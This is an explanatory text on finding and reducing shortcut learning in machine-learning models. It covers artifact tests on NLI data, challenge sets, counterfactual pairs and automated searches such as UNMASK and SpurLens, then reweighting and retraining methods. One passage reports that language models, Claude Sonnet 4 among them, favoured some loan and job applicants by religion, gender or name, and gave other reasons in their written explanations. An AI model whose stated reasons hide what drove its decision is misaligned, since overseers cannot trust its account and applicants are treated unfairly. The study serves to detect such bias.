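An inoculation prompt has to name the right shortcut, so a developer first needs a way to find it. The developer can check whether a feature correlates with the label in the training data without using a model, but must also test whether the trained model relies on that feature. In MNLI, for example, hypotheses with a negation are more often contradictions, but that correlation alone does not show whether BERT relies on negation to predict the label.

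### Testing the data for artifacts

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistical test for single words. Suppose a word appears in n examples, and a share p̂ of those examples has a particular label. If the word carried no information about the label, p̂ should be close to p₀, the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. The test measures the difference in standard errors:

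z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For a word found in 400 examples, 180 of them labelled contradiction, p̂ is 0.45 and the standard error is about 0.0236, so z is about 4.95. This would be overwhelming evidence if the word had been chosen in advance, but testing a whole vocabulary will produce some high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the roughly 28,000 words they tested in SNLI, which puts the cut-off at about z = 4.96. The word in the example falls just below the cut-off and would pass it if one more of its examples were labelled contradiction.

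The share a word needs in order to reach this cut-off depends on how common the word is:

| Examples containing the word | Share with one label needed to reach the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 40 | 70% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 37% |

Very common words can therefore count as artifacts even if they are only slightly unbalanced across labels. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, so they missed many of these words.

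Larger datasets have more words above the cut-off. In a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words exceeded it than in the full dataset. Gardner and colleagues explain this with a model of a biased writer, who thinks of balanced examples but discards some of those in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. If there are two labels and the writer discards these examples with probability r, the word appears with its favoured label in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writer leaves that share unchanged but makes the imbalance easier to detect.

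### Whether every such correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues go further than the test requires and argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, so every such correlation is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

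Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose 40% of restaurant reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the reviews that mention "pizza" are positive, so the word correlates with the label. But the label doesn't depend on the word, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive.

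A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" can be equally common in both, because some reviewers write "was delicious" and others "wasn't delicious". Its z would be near zero, yet replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment. Every word is uninformative only when all these proportions balance exactly, which Eisenstein expects to be extremely rare in real language. Someone therefore has to use knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a problem.

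*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation in NLI is an example of the second kind. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct answer, so a model that ignored negation would also make mistakes.

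The disagreement is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to classify real reviews, but object to relying on it when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands language. Eisenstein's view is more practical for someone looking for harmful shortcuts. The test produces a list of suspect correlations, and a person who knows the task can then say which ones might not hold on new data.

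### Challenge sets

To find out whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, you have to test the model. Gardner and colleagues tested a version of the language model ALBERT trained on SNLI by giving it single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a high z. But one-word inputs are so unnatural that the model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

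Challenge sets such as HANS use whole sentences, but an overall score can hide a failure. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa-base scored 74.5% on HANS. Its accuracy on pairs that contradict the shortcut was much less even:

| How the hypothesis relates to the premise | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same words in another arrangement | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.4% | 30.2% |
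| Is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa had largely stopped using the broadest version of the shortcut but still failed most of the time on the narrower versions. A good score on a challenge set therefore shows only that a model doesn't rely on the shortcut tested. A bad score can have causes other than the shortcut, such as unfamiliar sentence structures, which the matching pairs in HANS help to rule out. The main limitation is that someone has to suspect the shortcut before building the set.

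### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs give more direct evidence because the two versions of an input are nearly the same. If an edit removes a suspected cue but keeps the correct label, a model that relies on the cue should change its answer. If an edit keeps the cue but changes the correct label, a model that relies only on the cue should give the same answer as before. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same idea when they used rewritten responses to test reward models.

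The success of hypothesis-only classifiers shows that a model could ignore the premise, but not that models trained on full pairs do so. To test whether they do, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding an ox in a desert. The original premise put the girl in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. The new premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it an entailment.

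They edited 300 SNLI examples in this way and 300 from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. RoBERTa-base, trained on the unedited data, correctly labelled about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and 75% of the others, compared with 16% and 24% for the word-counting model. RoBERTa had evidently learned to use the premise despite the artifacts.

The paper describes RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. This suggests that something in those hypotheses still biased it towards "neutral". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that hand editing had limited the study's scale. Its own counterfactual tests showed that models trained on full inputs may still rely on part of the input, depending on the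 task and dataset.

Even a careful edit usually changes more than one thing. Removing a "not" without altering the meaning requires adding new words, which may themselves change the model's prediction. Someone also has to check that the edit has the intended effect on the correct label.

### UNMASK, stage by stage

The method in *UNMASK* automates the search for suspects as well as the tests. For NLI it started from 5,000 MNLI training pairs with balanced labels and worked as follows:

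1. GPT-4o read the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for whether the two sentences share more than half their words. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looked for errors in the code, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
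3. A program ran every pattern on the data and kept those that were significantly associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a separate part. The ten with the best combined scores for strength, frequency and precision went forward.
4. A screening test looked at examples where the pattern was present but pointed to the wrong label. If the trained model gave that label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern passed. All ten did.
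5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code from step 1 checked that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without knowing the intended answer.

A pattern counts as used by the model if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the change is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows seven of them. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with the label in the data, and a value of 1 means no association.

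| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
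| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | No | No |

The pattern with the strongest correlation was the only one that neither model appeared to use. The paper presents this as evidence that a correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, well over the threshold, and the pattern failed only the significance test. With 27 pairs, that test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

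The other three patterns that BERT used but RoBERTa did not are better evidence, because their effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points. The two models had the same training data, so checking the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

None of the sentiment patterns passed the test. In each of two film review datasets, ten patterns, mostly lists of words such as "superb" and "awful", correlated strongly with the labels. Five in one dataset and eight in the other occurred often enough to test. Edits that replaced them but kept the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.3 and 0.7 points, so its predictions followed the sentiment rather than the particular words. This fits Eisenstein's argument, because such words correlate with sentiment by expressing it. In the dataset with longer reviews, which averaged 231 tokens, the remaining text probably also contained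 many other clues. The experiment used one model and one training run.

A person checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 kept their correct label. The other five softened the meaning slightly, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", which could by itself move a prediction away from contradiction. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when an example contained more than one, so the measured effect of one pattern may include part of another's.

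The method can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. A full search on natural language inference (NLI) cost about $10 in language model fees.

### Retraining with automatic groups

The same lines of code can sort the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation. Many methods for reducing shortcuts need such groups, which people normally have to label.

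On NLI, the best method trained BERT together with a simple model given only the patterns, and gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. The method weakened the shortcut but did not remove it, since BERT still classified only 19% of contradicting pairs correctly when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise.

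On CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, the search found words for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". Retraining only the last layer on the automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

To check whether a cheaper search would do as well, *UNMASK* repeated the retraining of BERT with other lists of suspects:

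| Source of the suspected patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% |
| Single words most correlated with a label | 64.8% |
| The same kind of words after statistical filtering | 68.2% |
| Language model's suggestions without filtering | 65.1% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

The result depends on the retraining method. Pairing BERT with a simple model instead gave 69.3% with single words and 66.0% with the full method. Last-layer retraining worked best on CivilComments, but it did not help on NLI and lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI by 3.4 points.

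### Why confidence is a poor guide

A strong shortcut makes a model confident, so the simpler method of searching its least confident answers can miss the shortcut. This is why active learning would pass over the waterbird on land in the earlier example. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in factual questions.

Researchers invented 20,000 people with names, birthplaces, employers and other details, and trained small language models on half of them. A setting ρ controlled how often a surname determined a detail, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The researchers then tried to detect false answers using the model's uncertainty or its internal signals. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar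 people also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

A simplified version of Wang and colleagues' theory explains why a confidence threshold fails. Suppose that in one region of the data a surname predicts a label of +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the other 1%. The best prediction for a new person there is the average, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another region the surname is unrelated to the label, and the best prediction is 0. A rule that rejects predictions close to 0 will catch guesses in the second region but accept every new case in the first, including the 1% that are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a type of regression that approximates very wide neural networks, even when the model has memorised all its training examples.

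They also tested GPT-5 and three other large models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the names in the question and the model's usual answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When these appeared together more often, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often.

Some of that extra confidence may be justified, because names can also appear together when the answer is correct. The detection results on the two smaller models are clearer evidence, since they measure how well a method separates true answers from false ones. In the group with the most overlap, most methods did barely better than chance. But overlap in Wikipedia is a rough proxy for a spurious correlation. The study also tests recalled facts rather than classification.

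### Finding misleading cues in images

Finding a cue in a photograph takes a vision model, unlike finding a word in a sentence, which simple code can do. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for spurious cues in models that answer questions about images. For each type of object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then scores every image for each of these cues. For each cue, SpurLens takes the images with the highest and lowest scores and asks the model under test, in three different wordings, whether it can see the object. It treats the cue with the largest gap in "yes" answers between the two groups as the most likely shortcut.

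The table gives the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over types of object.

| Model | Finds the object, with the cue | Finds the object, without the cue | False "yes", with the cue | False "yes", without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
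| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when the cue was absent, and falsely reported objects about 5 to 23 times as often when the cue was present. LLaVA, for instance, tended to report birds wherever there was a bird feeder. Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the average somewhat, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that chance did not explain them.

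These comparisons use different photographs rather than counterfactual pairs, so a fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit than one in a street. The researchers partly addressed this in a further experiment by deleting the parts of each image that showed the object before giving it to three of the models. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The altered images were unlike anything the models normally receive, which probably raised both figures.

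Warning the models about the cue did not solve the problem. When the prompt named each object's strongest cue, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap on one dataset was 8.1 points, compared with 6.2 without the warning.

The search requires a large, varied set of images already labeled for whether the object is present. It is meant to find strong cues, but not all of them, so an object may have one even if the search finds none.

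### Searching with few labels and no suspects

With only a few dozen labels, correlations in the data reveal little. A word that appears in four of 48 labelled examples and has no connection to the labels would appear only in contradictions one time in 81. Several dozen words might each appear four times, so one or two such coincidences would be unsurprising. Testing the model is more promising because it does not require correct labels.

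Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for shortcuts in seven language models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 of the applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, it wrote two versions of an application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it, and the researchers compared the decisions.

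Only pairs in which the decision changes provide evidence. If a factor had no effect, the decision should change about equally often in each direction, and McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, that is about 92 more changes in the applicant's favour than against. The researchers corrected for the number of factors they tested and stopped early when a result was already clear or unlikely to become clear, which saved about a third of the cost.

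They also checked whether the models gave the factor as a reason. Claude mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, and instead described the same debts as too high in one case and acceptable in the other. Someone who relied on the model's written reasoning would usually have missed the shortcut. In hiring, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black people by about 3 to 5 points without saying so. For a third of the reported factors, though, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size included zero.

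The method used between 766 and 2,500 unlabelled inputs for each factor because effects this small are hard to detect. Detecting a strong shortcut would take far fewer. With 20 suspected factors and a significance level of 0.05, ten changed decisions are enough to confirm a factor if all ten change in the same direction. A cue that changes the decision in a fifth of cases would produce ten changes in about 50 pairs. The comparison requires only a model's decisions, so it should also work for a small classifier fine-tuned on a few dozen labels.

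The search can miss factors that the language model does not generate, and its edits occasionally produced unlikely applicants. It also cannot show whether a factor is spurious. For example, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, a skill that could be irrelevant to one job and essential to another.

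## Reducing reliance on a known or suspected shortcut

A developer's options for dealing with a suspected shortcut depend mainly on what they know about their examples. The most useful information is usually a group label, which records an example's combination of label and spurious feature, such as "waterbird on land". *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts existing methods into three tiers by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. Some methods instead require the developer to know the misleading cue.

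| What the developer needs | Method | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| A group label for every training example | Group distributionally robust optimisation | Training concentrates on the group with the highest loss |
| A small set with equal numbers from each group | Last-layer retraining | Only the final layer learns again, on the balanced set |
| Group labels on validation data | Error upweighting | A second model sees extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong |
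| Knowledge of the cue | Counterfactual examples, concept ablation, inoculation prompting | The examples, the network's internal signals or the training prompt |
| None of these | Interpolation, a penalty on weight changes | The internal representations, or how far the weights can move |

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to a majority group with a loss of 0.1 and 5% belong to a minority group with a loss of 2.0:

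average loss = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.195

worst-group loss = max(0.1, 2.0) = 2.0

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average. The two objectives can conflict when a change helps one group and harms the other. If relying more on the bird and less on the background cut the minority's loss to 1.0 but raised the majority's to 0.2, the average would rise to 0.24, so ordinary training would penalise the change. Group DRO would reward it because the worst group's loss would halve.

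Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each group a weight. Each training step multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model in proportion to them. If the two groups in the example start with equal weights and η is 0.1, the minority's weight grows to 55% after one update and, if the losses stay the same, 87% after ten. The method adds less than 5% to the training time.

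Group DRO may not help when a large network fits every training label, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. This happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train models to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO did clearly better than ordinary training even without further changes (76.9% against 60.0%), although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.

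Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting every training example, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while under ordinary training it fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong, and minimising the average loss concentrates those errors in the minority groups.

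Small groups are also easier to memorise. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term is 0.134C for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.017C for a group of 3,500. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight was less reliable than group DRO. On MNLI, with groups defined by label and whether the example contained a negation, it scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

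### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. For CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity group that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors as a substitute:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E.
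3. Train a new model on all the data, with each example in E repeated λ times.

The second model therefore minimises

L = λ × (sum of losses on E) + (sum of losses on the other examples).

The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut before it learns the exceptions. This worked well on Waterbirds, where the first model's error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training set, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. On MNLI, the hardest group's share rose only from 1.0% of the training set to 2.2% of the error set, and worst-group accuracy rose less, from 67.9% to 72.6%.

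Across four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. On CivilComments, one of the four, balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as group DRO.

The choice of individual images in the error set made little difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. This suggests that the benefit comes from changing the mixture of groups rather than from repeating especially instructive examples.

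### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer makes a prediction from a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, then keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression, so fitting it takes minutes even on large datasets.

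The method can work only if the network has already learned the core feature. This was checked by training ResNet-50 models on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then testing them on the usual images and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
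| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. It had the information it needed but gave too much weight to the background, much as BERT could tell subjects from objects but still failed on HANS.

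Pretraining probably supplied some of that knowledge, since ImageNet contains many kinds of bird. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks without pretraining. They joined an easy picture of a digit to a harder picture that determined the true label. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did less well when the feature was the difference between a car and a truck.

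Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced ImageNet models' preference for texture over shape. On images where the two conflict, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0% after retraining on images with altered textures. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

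Some later studies reported gains from retraining on data as unbalanced as the training set, which would have meant that the method didn't need better-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of those gains to hidden improvements in balance. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining generally beat ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the original training set.

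Automatic feature reweighting, one method they examined, creates this balance without group labels. It weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first model assigned to the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 4, an example with a p of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with a p of 0.9. Examples with mismatched birds tend to have a low p, so they get more weight.

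### When wrong labels look like counterexamples

An example with a wrong label also gets a low p, because the model reasonably gives a different label more probability. Methods that emphasise examples the model gets wrong therefore also emphasise mislabelled ones.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this by randomly flipping training labels. Its own method, POTER, weights training images without using the model's mistakes. It compares each training image with validation images that have the same label and come mainly from minority groups. For each training image i, it calculates a score fᵢ, which is high if giving the image more weight would make the training set less like the validation images. The image's weight in training is proportional to e^(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights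 differ.

| Method | Waterbirds, no flipped labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

These are worst-group accuracies. Group DRO loses accuracy even though it has the correct groups, because it keeps increasing the weight of a group whose loss stays high due to bad labels. POTER avoids this because a landbird wrongly labelled as a waterbird doesn't resemble the waterbirds in the validation set. It needs that set to have correct labels and examples from the relevant groups, so careful annotation is still necessary, but for fewer images.

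### Where the benchmark results stand

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for each method. The last-layer retraining figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the others come from Jo and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO (2019) | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| Error upweighting (2021) | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
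| Last-layer retraining (2022) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| POTER (2026) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

Accuracy on these benchmarks has barely improved since 2022, and recent methods have mostly improved by needing fewer group labels. *SAGE* (2026), whose method adds generated images to the training data, still lists the 92.9% from last-layer retraining as the best Waterbirds result in its comparison.

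A method's rank on one benchmark does not reliably predict its rank on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found only a mild correlation between methods' results on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative one between Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark. Results also depend on the training set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer on features from a deliberately simple model, and its worst-group accuracies differed greatly from published ones.

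Multimodal language models can label these birds without fine-tuning, but the problem remains. Hosseini and colleagues found significant performance gaps between images with and without the usual background in every such model they tested on Waterbirds. They caution that the models may also struggle with the pasted images because the images look artificial.

### Editing the training examples

A developer who knows the cue can change the examples instead of reweighting them. Counterfactual pairs can be used to train models as well as test them. For the overlap shortcut, an annotator could change the entailed hypothesis "The doctors visited" to "The lawyer visited the doctors", which keeps the word overlap with the premise but changes the label.

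A model trained on counterfactually edited pairs can still rely on other spurious cues. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) attributes this to a lack of variety in the edits. When an edit changes the label, every feature the annotator left alone has the same value under both labels, so it looks irrelevant within the pair even if it matters to the task. If annotators create contradictions mostly by adding "not", the model learns that negation matters but sees few examples where a changed number or swapped roles create the contradiction. The new examples may even strengthen the old link between negation and contradiction.

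Language models can write more varied edits at low cost, but their output needs checking because some of GPT-4o's edits in *UNMASK* slightly changed the meaning. Corrections can also overshoot or replace one bias with another, as they did in the work on reward models.

### Training on many shortcuts at once

If edits aimed at one cue protect only against that cue, training on many different cues might protect a model more broadly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested this with SpuriVerse, a set of 124 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with its own misleading cue. In one photograph, a person holding an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining.

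The questions began as GPT-4o's mistakes on existing benchmarks:

1. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong.
2. It judged that a spurious cue could explain 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without, all with the same correct answer.
4. The researchers kept the 124 questions for which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

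Fifteen vision-language models, released up to early 2025, scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The low scores are partly due to selection, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. They did not select the generated pictures with the cue in that way, and the best score on those was 51.5%.

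Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and this had a much larger effect. They used 70% of the cues for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so the test cues were new to the models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
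|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on new cues but lowered it on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on new cues.

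The paper suggests that the models learned to consider the whole scene instead of the most prominent clue, and that their ordinary performance had depended partly on shortcuts. But the models could instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because in every training picture with a cue, the answer it suggested was wrong. That habit would also carry over to new cues, and it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without a cue would help separate the two explanations.

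### Mixing majority and minority examples

Interpolation changes the network's internal representations of examples, which saves anyone from having to write new ones. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small, weak model and treat its errors as minority examples. Then, whenever the main model trains on a majority example xᵢ, they mix in a random minority example xⱼ with the same label:

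z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is the model's representation of x, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The model learns to predict the shared label from z.

Suppose a representation contains a core signal, which is +1 in both examples, and a shortcut signal, which is +1 in the majority example and −1 in the minority one. Mixing the examples leaves the core signal at +1 but reduces the shortcut signal to 1 − 2λ (0.5 on average), where λ is the minority example's weight. This makes the shortcut a weaker clue to the label.

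The next table compares the method with others using BERT. The first two columns average results on three sentence-pair datasets, including MNLI.

| Method | Ordinary test data | Data from a different distribution | CivilComments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.5% |
| Error upweighting | 86.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.0% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
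| Group DRO | 87.1% | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| Interpolation | 87.4% | 67.1% | 73.9% |

Interpolation did best on the harder tests and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary data. It also helped larger models. The accuracy of T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. Like error upweighting, interpolation needs a first model whose mistakes are mostly counterexamples, and at least one counterexample for each label.

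### Removing a concept or a memorised exception

Interpretability tools can sometimes find a direction in a network's internal signals that corresponds to an unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove that direction while the model trains. If h is the internal signal and v is a direction of length 1, the network continues with

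h′ = h − (h · v)v

so training cannot use the concept to fit the labels. When they applied this to emergent misalignment, it cut misaligned answers about tenfold without any change to the training data. The method requires access to the model's weights, and someone has to recognise which directions represent the unwanted concept. It could also do harm if the direction carries information that the task needs, as negation does in NLI.

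You and colleagues instead target the few parts of a network that seem to store memorised minority examples. They copy the network without the 0.01% of units that have the largest weights or gradients, then train the full network to predict the label while representing each image much as the reduced copy does. This discourages the full network from relying on those units.

Worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. For a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, it rose by 23.8 and 9.5 points. These gains support the idea that memorisation contributes to the failures, but the new training also compares differently altered versions of each image, which can improve a network's features for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Repeating the training using a copy with randomly chosen units removed would show how much the choice of units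 matters.

### What remains usable with few labels

Most of these experiments used thousands of labelled examples. A random sample of 64 Waterbirds images would contain, on average, about three birds on mismatched backgrounds, including fewer than one waterbird on land. Group DRO can do little with a group of one image, because the network can memorise that image and bring the group's loss to zero. Error upweighting has a similar problem, since a model that fits all 64 labels leaves no errors to upweight.

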